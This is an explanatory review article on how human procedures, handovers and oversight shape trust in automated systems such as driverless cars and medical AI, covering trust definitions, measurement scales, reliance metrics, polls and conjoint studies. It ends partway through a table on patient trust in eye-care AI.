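# How human procedures and handover design shape public trust in automated systems

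## What trust in an automated system means

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to depend on machines that make decisions or carry out tasks for them. Early work covered decision aids, aircraft cockpits and process plants, and later work expanded to self-driving cars and medical artificial intelligence (AI).

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, described hypothetical medical visits to 3,000 US adults. In each visit, a patient with a rash steps into a booth, a camera photographs the rash, and an AI model gives a first diagnosis. The researchers randomly varied whether a clinician was present, along with other features such as how well the AI performed. On average across these variations, respondents were clearly more likely to choose a visit with a clinician. Whether a clinician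 would also make the diagnosis more accurate is a separate question, and distinguishing accuracy from patients' preferences requires separate terms.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The agent can be a machine or another person. Much later work starts from their review, *Trust in automation*.

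Lee and See define trust as an attitude, drawing on a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Other researchers had defined it further along the chain, as a willingness to be vulnerable or as the act of taking a risk. Reliance, meaning what a person does with the system, comes at the end of the chain. Workload, confidence in one's own skill, and lack of time can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no chance to switch it on.

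People just as often rely on a system without trusting it. A passenger who takes a driverless taxi because the last bus has gone relies on the car for the whole journey but may trust it very little. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap in an early experiment, where information about an advice-giving program helped users judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

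Trustworthiness is how far a system, together with the people and procedures around it, deserves trust, regardless of how much anyone trusts it. Lee and See give an example of people trusting a system that did not deserve it. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also describe the reverse, in paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

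Whether an automated system is trustworthy depends partly on the people and procedures around it. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) considers an AI component with a known bias that a human reviewer corrects before any decision goes out. For the person who receives the decision, the system as a whole can be trustworthy even though the component is not. A badly run system can also be untrustworthy even though its AI component is sound.

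Finally, acceptance is agreement to the system's use. In a 2026 survey, men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer instead of treating it at once rated urologists, radiologists and pathologists against AI on scales from 0 to 10. They trusted AI less than physicians but were highly willing to take part in AI-assisted care (*Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*). One possible explanation is that patients will accept a tool they only partly trust if a doctor they trust stays in charge. Acceptance also differs from reliance, because a hospital can buy a diagnostic program that its clinicians then ignore.

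Researchers do not apply these distinctions consistently. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and note that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. When two studies both report a rise in trust, one may therefore have measured people's opinion of a system and the other their decision to rely on it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information people base trust on into three kinds. Performance covers what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is and how well it serves the task. Process covers how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended.

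Lee and See were mainly concerned with the machine itself, but the arrangements around it also affect how people judge its performance, process and purpose. A driver's experience of a car's performance includes each handover, the transfer of driving from car to human or back, so a car that cruises smoothly but hands over badly has a poor record. For a patient, the process behind a diagnosis consists of the software and any checks the clinic requires. A takeover request, the car's signal for the driver to resume driving, relates to purpose because it marks the limit of the conditions the designers planned for. Training affects all three, and Lee and See recommend teaching operators a system's expected reliability, the mechanisms that govern its behaviour and its intended use.

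Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these bases, but it can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. It does not always begin with performance, since a briefing or leaflet can create trust before people have any evidence of how the system performs. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it considerably from the start, although they had seen little of how it performed.

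People also base trust on categories, such as a person's profession. According to Lee and See, they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated. This is probably the main way a procedure could reassure someone who never sees it in operation. But rules raise expectations while events stay normal, and can damage trust when they don't. Enforcing procedures will also do little to win trust if people's real objection is about values, such as whose interests the system serves.

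In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir looked at trust from the person's perspective. They examined 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, and divided the variation in trust into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Procedures barely change it, at least in the short run. A trusting disposition is not the same as gullibility. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%.

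Situational trust varies with the setting, including the difficulty of the task and the operator's workload. Procedures affect this kind of trust most directly, because they can change the setting without changing the machine. For example, a manager might give the person monitoring the system five other jobs, or a clinic might put a doctor in the room.

Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a particular system. Training builds some of it before first use, and each handover then raises or lowers it. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, studied learned trust in two driving-simulator experiments, measuring it repeatedly during an automated drive. In the first, every participant experienced a system-initiated takeover but only some experienced a malfunction, so the researchers could separate the effect of a fault from that of a planned handover.

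Learned trust also has inertia. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how it changes. In its simplest form,

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is present trust, T* is the level that the machine's current behaviour would support, and τ is a time constant. After a fault, trust falls fastest at first and then more and more slowly, and it recovers the same way. A time-series model of this kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. The larger τ is, the longer a person goes on trusting a machine that has got worse, or doubting one that engineers have repaired.

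Hoff and Bashir reviewed only studies in which participants worked with an automated system towards a goal. Their layers of trust therefore describe operators, and applying them to pedestrians or patients goes beyond the studies reviewed.

### Calibrated trust, and an objection to it

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and invites misuse, as on the *Royal Majesty*. Undertrust falls short of that capability and leads to disuse, as in the paper mills. Lee and See's first piece of design advice is therefore to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. A procedure that makes people more trusting is an improvement only if they trusted the system too little before.

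A person's overall trust can match a system's average performance and still be wrong in particular situations. Lee and See add two concepts: resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good automation from poor, and specificity, which is whether they trust the right function at the right time. Suppose a car holds its lane well on a dry motorway but badly in heavy rain. A driver who trusts it moderately in all weather will be too cautious on the dry road and too relaxed in the rain.

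Erin Chiou and John Lee, the co-author of the 2004 review, objected in 2023 that research had concentrated on calibration and neglected the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation. Calibration suits supervisory control, where a person watches a machine do a well-defined job and needs to know when to step in. It suits shared work less well, because goals conflict and each side has to adjust to the other. Chiou and John Lee argue that designers should support a continuing process of trusting through "responsivity", which Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, describe as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Chiou and Jessica Lee also argue that more information will not always help, because an overloaded person may pass the work, and the sense of responsibility for it, to the machine.

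The objection is reasonable for handovers, because a driver may accurately understand a car's limits and still get a takeover request when they cannot act on it. But calibration is easier to test, since anyone can compare stated trust with a measured error rate. Responsivity has no such test yet. Chiou and Jessica Lee offer five working criteria, including whether the machine gives timely notice when it lacks the resources for a task, and describe the scoring tool as still in development.

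### Operators and the public

Operator trust is the attitude of the person who works with the system, such as a driver, clinician or remote agent. Public trust is the willingness of patients, passengers, bystanders and citizens to be exposed to a system they do not operate. The two differ largely because each group can see different things. *From resistance to reliance* (2026) is an interview study of 18 radiologists at two hospitals in the Netherlands and Switzerland. All of them had used AI in clinical or research work, and seven had helped to train, test or develop algorithms, so they had seen such tools succeed and fail. A patient being scanned sees only the hospital, some of its staff and perhaps a news story.

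Knowles and Richards argue that members of the public can seldom do what the usual models of trust assume, which is to form a belief about a system, decide whether to accept the risk, and act. People lack the expertise to judge an AI system, often do not know that one is involved, and have no practical way to refuse. They can instead trust or distrust the surrounding rules and their enforcement, which Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution" and distinguish from the companies that make the products. Confidence in this institution grows when its representatives visibly show that rules exist and that breaking them has consequences. Explaining to the public how an algorithm works might even backfire, because it implies that individuals have to do the checking themselves.

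This is a sociological argument without survey data of its own, and it fits hidden AI better than cases where people knowingly choose an automated system, such as hailing a driverless taxi. Bracic and colleagues make a related point about medicine. Patients probably cannot evaluate medical performance, and their trust in clinicians correlates with perceived empathy, communication and knowledge of the patient, rather than directly with competence. If trust in AI works similarly, a clinician's presence could reassure patients whether or not it improves accuracy.

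Trust in institutions does not have to carry over to machines. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes two reasons people may view AI favourably. Some trust institutions to steer it. Others may consider existing institutions corrupt, biased or ineffective and imagine AI as a better alternative. A visible human overseer might make this second group trust the system less.

### Who is driving, and who is in the loop

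Whether a person in a car counts as an operator or a member of the public depends on how much of the driving the car does. The most common scale for measuring this is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives; the car may warn or intervene for a moment |
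| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Watches the road throughout while the car steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | May look away, but must respond to a takeover request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Need not take over, within set limits such as one city |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Need not take over anywhere |

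The levels describe the roles people are expected to fill, with no assurance that they fill them. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 or 2 is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can change level during a trip. At Level 3, the person behind the wheel is close to a passenger until the system requests a takeover, and then has to become an operator within seconds. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the scale and the understanding and needs of its audiences, who include car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers. The paper adds that a clearly better scale is hard to devise.

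Medicine has no comparable scale of automation levels. The common term there is "human in the loop", meaning a person who can accept, change or reject a machine's output before it takes effect. A clinician who reviews an AI diagnosis before the patient receives it fits this definition, but a driver at Level 2 does not quite fit, because the car's steering takes effect at once and the driver can only correct it. Both can intervene, but whether they do so well is an empirical question, especially because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

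### Two claims about procedures

Arguments for human oversight often conflate two claims. The first is that procedures such as a clinician's review, driver training or a well-timed takeover request reduce the number of people who come to harm. The second is that people who see or hear of these procedures believe the system is safer and become more willing to be exposed to it. Evidence for the first claim has to come from errors, crashes and missed diagnoses, and evidence for the second from people's attitudes and choices.

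Bracic and colleagues ask how different forms of AI governance relate to patients' trust and choices, leaving aside which forms best ensure that AI is safe and effective. Co-author Nicholson Price gives a reason to separate these questions when he warns health systems, as Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?*, against assuming that clinicians will always have the training, time or skill to oversee AI in an individual visit. A procedure that raises confidence without reducing errors can produce overtrust. People who trust the system too little may not trust it more if a procedure prevents errors out of public view.

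## How trust is measured

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers infer trust from people's answers to questionnaires and polls, what they do with a system, and their choices between imagined systems. Each method measures something slightly different, so a new procedure can appear to raise trust on one measure and leave another unchanged.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from a 2000 paper by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". The HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of human–robot interaction scales, reproduces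 all 12. In the original scoring, the researcher subtracts each distrust rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then averages the 12 scores.

This scoring can give the same result to someone with no opinion of a system and someone with a mixed one. Suppose a newcomer who knows nothing about the system answers 1 to every statement. The five distrust ratings become 7s when reversed, and the average is 3.5. A regular user who has seen the system both succeed and fail might answer 4 to every trust statement, 5 to four of the distrust statements and 6 to the fifth. After reversal, that average is also 3.5.

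In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single score is justified. They showed 1,485 US residents two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. In the failures, the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing, or the chatbot gave wrong answers to simple questions. The scale separated good systems from bad ones, with average trust of 4.10 for the safe car and 2.06 for the dangerous one. But a model with one underlying factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though it still fell short of the usual standard on one index. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian, Bisantz and Drury had found about −0.95 and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski and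 colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and never combining them.

The wording of the items may explain part of this split. People sometimes misread negative statements or skip over the negation, and their answers to those statements then resemble each other for reasons unrelated to distrust. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, an analysis of a large national survey in China, gives an example from another trust scale. Answers to a positive item and a reverse-worded item barely correlated, though both items were meant to measure belief in the technology's competence.

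The original scale also has problems that separate scores do not solve. According to the HRI Scale Database, it follows 6 of 13 good practices in scale construction. Jian, Bisantz and Drury did not define trust, and they reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. They tested single words during development and did not report how these became statements. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, and found that it skews answers towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two groups who answered the same version is safer, provided the skew affects both equally.

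Twelve statements also take too long to answer repeatedly during a task. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) introduced a short form with three of them, on which respondents rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable they find it and how much they can trust it. In two experiments with about 180 people each, the paper found that scores were lower for an assistant that performed worse or treated users less fairly. Scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the assistant's recommendations, but neither experiment recorded whether they did. All three statements come from the trust half of the scale, so the short form cannot distinguish active distrust from a lack of trust.

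Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, compared trust scores with behaviour. Their scale has five trust and five distrust statements about a specific piece of health advice, and the short version has two of each. Participants in the UK read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice from an AI model and chose again. For 146 of the 385 participants, the advice differed from their first choice, so they could switch to it. Trust scores on the new scale correlated 0.35 with switching, and scores on the Jian scale correlated 0.24. The new scale therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in switching. With only 146 people, the margins of error overlap considerably, so the newer scale's advantage is uncertain.

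Many researchers write their own items or borrow a few. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), a study of highly automated vehicles, measured trust with two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* averaged perceived trust, perceived transparency and the likelihood of acting on a recommendation. A clinician who distrusted a recommendation because they found it completely transparent would therefore get a middling score. Even established scales may not be interchangeable. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's theory and found they measure different things.

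### What people do

Behavioural measures avoid the problems of wording. The simplest is the share of a system's recommendations that people accept, but acceptance can be a coincidence, since a doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis did not need the system's advice. Researchers therefore often record an answer before and after the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of this kind. "Switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the system's. "Weight of advice" applies to numerical estimates and is usually calculated as

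weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, the weight given to the advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Cars often give drivers no advice to accept, so researchers observe how often drivers switch the automation on, how often they take over without a request, and where they look. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists gaze, heart-rate variability and use of the automation as measures of trust, alongside six questionnaires. A driver who looks away from the road for longer may trust the car more, but may also be bored or have received a text message. Drivers may likewise take over because they distrust the automation or because they enjoy driving.

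Physical signals are even harder to interpret. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) found that software for reading facial expressions did not detect when people in a driving simulator felt unsafe.

Reliance on a system can reflect workload rather than trust, so behaviour alone is an ambiguous measure of trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a review of 96 papers, found that researchers most often combined behavioural measures with a questionnaire. Behaviour reveals less about the public's trust than about operators' trust, since patients, for example, often have no chance to accept or reject a system's output.

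### A worked example of calibration

Trust scores and acceptance rates cannot show whether people rely on a system at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so researchers have to count the two separately.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right in 90 of them. Ann follows it every time. Ben follows 85 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. Carl follows the same number of answers as Ben but picks them roughly at random.

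| | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers followed | 100 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Right answers followed | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 | 79 of 90 |
| Wrong answers followed | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Final answers correct | 90 | 92 | 80 |

Ann and Ben could both honestly rate the system 6 out of 7 for reliability, because it was right nine times out of ten. A questionnaire measuring their overall opinion would miss the main difference between them, which is how they handled the 10 errors. Ann accepted all 10, an over-reliance rate of 100%. Ben accepted 3, a rate of 30%, but also rejected 5 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of about 6%. In Lee and See's terms, Ben's trust has better resolution. The acceptance rate also misses such differences, since Ben and Carl both followed 88 answers but Carl made 12 more mistakes.

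Ben gets only two more answers right than Ann, but the difference can matter a great deal. If each of the system's 10 errors were a missed tumour, Ann would miss 10 and Ben 3. Ben's 5 mistaken rejections might lead to 5 unnecessary scans. With more than two possible answers, Ben's advantage could shrink, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee finding the right one.

Most experiments score calibration more crudely. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, researchers usually give one group a reliable system and another group an unreliable one, and treat trust as calibrated if the reliable system gets higher ratings. This shows only that people trust the reliable system more, not that they trust either system the right amount. One group might rate a system that is right 95% of the time at 6, while the other rates a system that is right half the time at 5 and still badly overtrusts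 it. Other researchers calculate how closely trust follows changes in reliability, but people can overreact or underreact to a change.

A more direct method compares behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate some to an automated aid. Because participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate for a given level of reliability. Delegating more than that number, such as 18, might count as overtrust, and delegating fewer, such as 10, as undertrust. Only 18 of the 96 papers included a behavioural measure of this kind.

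Over-reliance is harder to measure in good systems because people have few errors to catch. Ben's 30% is based on 10 cases, so his true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. Experimenters often avoid this problem by making their systems fail frequently. In one study in the review, reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. People who experience frequent errors probably learn to look for them, so the results may underestimate over-reliance on a system that seldom fails.

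### Opinion polls

Polls are one of the main sources of evidence on public trust because they reach people who have never used a system. Their results depend heavily on whether the question is about trust, comfort or safety.

In 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that British people's greatest fear is job losses, so the figure does not only measure concern about crashes. A better takeover request or a more attentive remote operator would not reduce the fear of job losses.

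Comfort and perceived safety can also differ. Most people in YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* were uncomfortable with the cars, but respondents tended to believe that the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Comfort also depends on the type of vehicle. Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*.

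A single survey question about whether driverless cars are "safe" can mix judgements about different risks, such as crime and crashes. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026. About 23% rated driverless ride-hailing services such as Waymo safe or very safe from crime and harassment, while 17% gave that rating to Uber or Lyft rides with a driver. Women in particular felt safer from crime without a driver (21% against 13%), probably because there is one less stranger in the car. Only 9% of respondents considered driverless vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any mode of transport in the survey. USC's researchers could not tell whether this low rating reflected distrust of the technology or worry about how other drivers would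 react to it.

Only 5% of the respondents had used a driverless service in the previous year, so most of the answers describe expectations formed from news stories, conversations and seeing the cars in traffic. Riders might well answer differently, but any difference would be hard to attribute to their experience. About 64 of the 1,280 respondents were riders, so a percentage calculated for them alone would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way.

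Self-selection is a bigger problem, and a larger sample would not remove it. In the USC survey, younger people and those with at least a bachelor's degree were more likely to have used the services. People who already trust the cars are also more likely to ride in them, so riders could report more trust than non-riders even if riding changed nobody's mind. Adjusting for age and education would help, but it cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as a liking for new technology. A fairer test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group of willing people and later compare trust between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not.

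### Choice experiments

A poll can show that people want safe cars and human supervision, but not how much of one they would give up to get the other. Conjoint experiments address this by making people choose between whole packages. The researcher divides a service into features, called attributes, and gives each one several possible values, called levels. For a driverless taxi, the attributes might be the price, waiting time, crash rate and whether a remote worker watches the ride. A computer creates two taxis with randomly chosen levels, the respondent chooses one, and the process repeats with new pairs. Bracic and colleagues' survey of medical visits uses the same kind of random variation.

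Because the levels are random, taxis with a remote worker are on average just as cheap, quick and safe as taxis without one. If respondents choose 56% of the taxis with a remote worker and 44% of those without, the worker's presence accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points. This is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. It can be written as

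AMCE(a, b) = E[Y(a, X) − Y(b, X)]

where a is the level of interest and b is the baseline level, here a remote worker and no remote worker. Y is 1 if the respondent chooses the taxi and 0 if not. X stands for everything else in the pair, meaning the taxi's other attributes and all the attributes of its rival. E is the average over respondents and over the combinations of X in the experiment. An AMCE always refers to a baseline, so "a remote worker adds 12 points" makes sense only in comparison with having none.

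The size of an AMCE also depends on the levels the researcher chooses. Suppose each 10-point reduction in crashes, compared with human drivers, adds 3 points to a taxi's chance of being chosen. If the experiment offers taxis with 10% or 20% fewer crashes, the effect of safety is 3 points, and the remote worker appears four times as important as safety. If it offers 10% or 90% fewer, the effect is 24 points, and safety appears twice as important as the worker, even though respondents' preferences are the same in both versions. Any claim that people care more about human presence than about accuracy should therefore be reported with the range of accuracy levels tested.

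Averages can also hide disagreement. If a remote worker raises the chance of choosing a taxi by 50 points for 40% of respondents and lowers it by 10 points for the other 60%, the AMCE is +14 points, even though most respondents slightly prefer a taxi without one. Respondents who would refuse both taxis may still have to pick one, and no respondent has to ride in the taxi they choose.

Random assignment also can't control what respondents assume. Someone may believe that a remote worker prevents crashes even when the description already gives the crash rate. Their preference for supervision would then partly reflect that belief, and the experiment could not separate its effect from that of reassurance.

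### Measuring change over time

None of these instruments yet tracks well how the same people's trust changes after a real change in procedure, such as a hospital beginning to require a clinician's review of every AI diagnosis. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed; all the experiments took place online or in laboratories. In almost half of the papers, the same participants experienced more than one condition, but experimenters had created those conditions. Kopka and colleagues describe their scale as a measure of trust in one piece of advice at one moment. Scharowski and colleagues call for longitudinal studies of how trust and distrust develop and affect behaviour in real settings.

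Short questionnaires make it more practical to study how a new procedure affects trust, but comparing trust before and after the change at one hospital would not be enough, because news stories and general familiarity with AI also change trust. A second hospital that keeps its old procedure can serve as a comparison. If average trust rises from 4.2 to 4.8 where the procedure changes and from 4.2 to 4.5 where it does not, the estimated effect is 0.3, assuming the two hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers would also need to check whether patients noticed the new procedure, ideally after measuring their trust, because a question about the reviewing clinician could be how patients first learn that there is one.

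## How the public weighs accuracy against human presence and official approval

In ordinary care it is hard to tell whether patients are responding to a system's accuracy, the people around it or official approval, because a well-run clinic tends to offer all three. Conjoint experiments can separate these influences. In the rash survey by Bracic and colleagues, 3,000 respondents each compared six pairs of visits, for a total of 36,000 rated visits. Every visit used AI, and all cost the same.

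The researchers varied how well the AI performed, what patients heard about its training data, whether a clinician was present, and which bodies had approved or certified the AI. Those bodies were the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices; the local hospital; and the Mayo Clinic, a prominent medical centre that stood in for proposed national testing laboratories. Respondents chose one visit from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

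| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner (GP) | 0.325 (0.310 to 0.339) |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | 0.248 (0.234 to 0.262) |
| AI as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | 0.191 (0.177 to 0.205) |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 (0.173 to 0.195) |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 0.119 (0.106 to 0.131) |
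| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 0.111 (0.101 to 0.121) |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 0.111 (0.101 to 0.121) |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 0.078 (0.068 to 0.088) |

These are average marginal component effects, so 0.184 means a difference of 18.4 percentage points. Respondents chose roughly 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

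### Does accuracy matter most?

The AI's performance had the largest single effect, which led Bracic and colleagues to conclude that it mattered most. But that effect is measured against an AI that performs worse than a GP. Improving an AI from GP level to better than specialists adds only 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. If the clinician's effect is similar at every level of performance, a hospital with a GP-level system would attract more patients by putting a clinician in the room than by buying a better model.

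The four procedural effects (the clinician, the FDA, the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital) sum to 48.4 points, compared with 32.5 for the best AI. But the sum is meaningful only if each effect stays the same size when the procedures are combined, and Bracic and colleagues say their design cannot evaluate combinations of governance. A patient who knows the FDA has approved a system may gain little more reassurance from the Mayo Clinic, which would make the true total smaller. So the survey supports the conclusion that moving from poor to excellent accuracy changes more choices than any one procedure does, which is a narrower claim than its headline.

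Respondents also knew only that a clinician was "present during the visit". The researchers meant this to represent oversight, but respondents weren't told that the clinician would check the diagnosis. Some probably assumed so, while others may have wanted someone to talk to. In their written explanations, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician.

Local certification influenced patients less than the other procedures did, although it may greatly improve safety. An AI model can perform differently in different hospitals, and a local review can establish whether it works where the patient is being treated. Bracic and colleagues therefore argue for more investment in local review.

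Respondents preferred AI trained on data representative of the US population, but they treated AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients no differently from AI whose training data was not described. Perhaps they assume the data is unrepresentative when they are told nothing about it. If so, a hospital loses little by disclosing such data.

Other research suggests patients are less willing to put accuracy first. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) describes work by Longoni and Bonezzi in which most people preferred a human provider to AI even when the human was more likely to misdiagnose them. The two findings are compatible because every visit in the rash survey used AI, so respondents could not avoid it. People may care a great deal about accuracy when choosing between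 AI services and still be reluctant to give up a doctor for a more accurate machine.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran an experiment with 634 people in the United States, who considered care from AI alone, from a physician using AI, or from a physician without it. Concerns about trust, communication and legal liability varied across the scenarios, but perceived performance risk did not differ significantly. This suggests that doctors appeal to people partly for reasons other than expected accuracy. Concerns also persisted when the physician stayed in control of the AI.

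### Willingness to use a device, and trust in its results

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 US patients about an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. The patients read information labels for the app, only some of which included a statement about oversight by the patient's own health care provider. The labels also varied in seven other items, including accuracy and regulatory approval.

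In one experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time. The oversight statement raised their intention to use the app, with an odds ratio of 1.47 (95% interval 1.12 to 1.94). An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a higher rating, so if half of the patients would otherwise have said they were likely to use the app, a ratio of 1.47 would raise that share to about 60%. For agreement with "I would trust the results from this AI device", the ratio was only 1.21, and its interval of 0.94 to 1.55 includes 1, which would mean no effect. High accuracy raised both trust (1.48) and intention to use (1.59).

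A patient might reasonably become more willing to use the app even without more trust in its results, because a doctor would deal with any mistakes. Patients who read about oversight were also less inclined to seek a second opinion, perhaps because they counted the doctor's check as one.

The evidence for this split is weaker than the two ratios suggest. Their intervals overlap considerably. Zhu and colleagues also adjusted both results for how credible patients found the label, and the oversight statement had made the label more credible. If the statement increases trust in the app partly by making the label more credible, the adjustment removed that part of its effect.

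In a second experiment, the same patients chose between labels side by side, and this time oversight raised both measures. It added 15.5 percentage points to the probability that patients would trust a device more than the other one, and 17.9 points to the probability that they would rather use it. Direct comparison may reveal small differences in trust that separate ratings miss.

Bracic and colleagues found a similar gap. A clinician and a GP-level AI had almost the same effect on which visit people chose, but the GP-level AI raised their trust in the diagnosis more. In each of these comparisons, human oversight raises acceptance somewhat more than trust. Regulatory approval was less consistent, raising trust more than acceptance when patients compared labels, but acceptance more than trust when they rated labels one at a time.

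Patients also differed in how much they valued oversight. It raised acceptance by 25.3 points among those who were at most somewhat familiar with AI, and by 9.6 points among those who knew it well. Among people aged 55 or over, it raised acceptance by 30.1 points, more than twice the effect in either younger group. An average for the whole public therefore understates how much a doctor's involvement matters to older patients, who are also more likely to have heart trouble.

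Some procedures that could matter for safety had little effect on trust. Trust differed by 0.1 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 2.4, between labels that promised proactive audits of the device and labels that promised a response to faults after they appeared. A company that cared only about public trust would therefore have little reason to pay for the audits. External testing added 2.8 points more than internal testing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such procedures are too abstract for most patients, and that the instructions may already have reassured people by saying that their own provider had recommended the device.

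### Whether the doctor judges first

Doctors can look at an AI system's output alongside a patient's scans, or form their own opinion before they see it. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested whether this timing matters to patients. People in Germany imagined themselves at four eye appointments. The doctor worked without AI, used AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

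In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Several participants wrote that they would prefer the doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the researchers varied the order in a second experiment with 570 people.

| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
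|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlights, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
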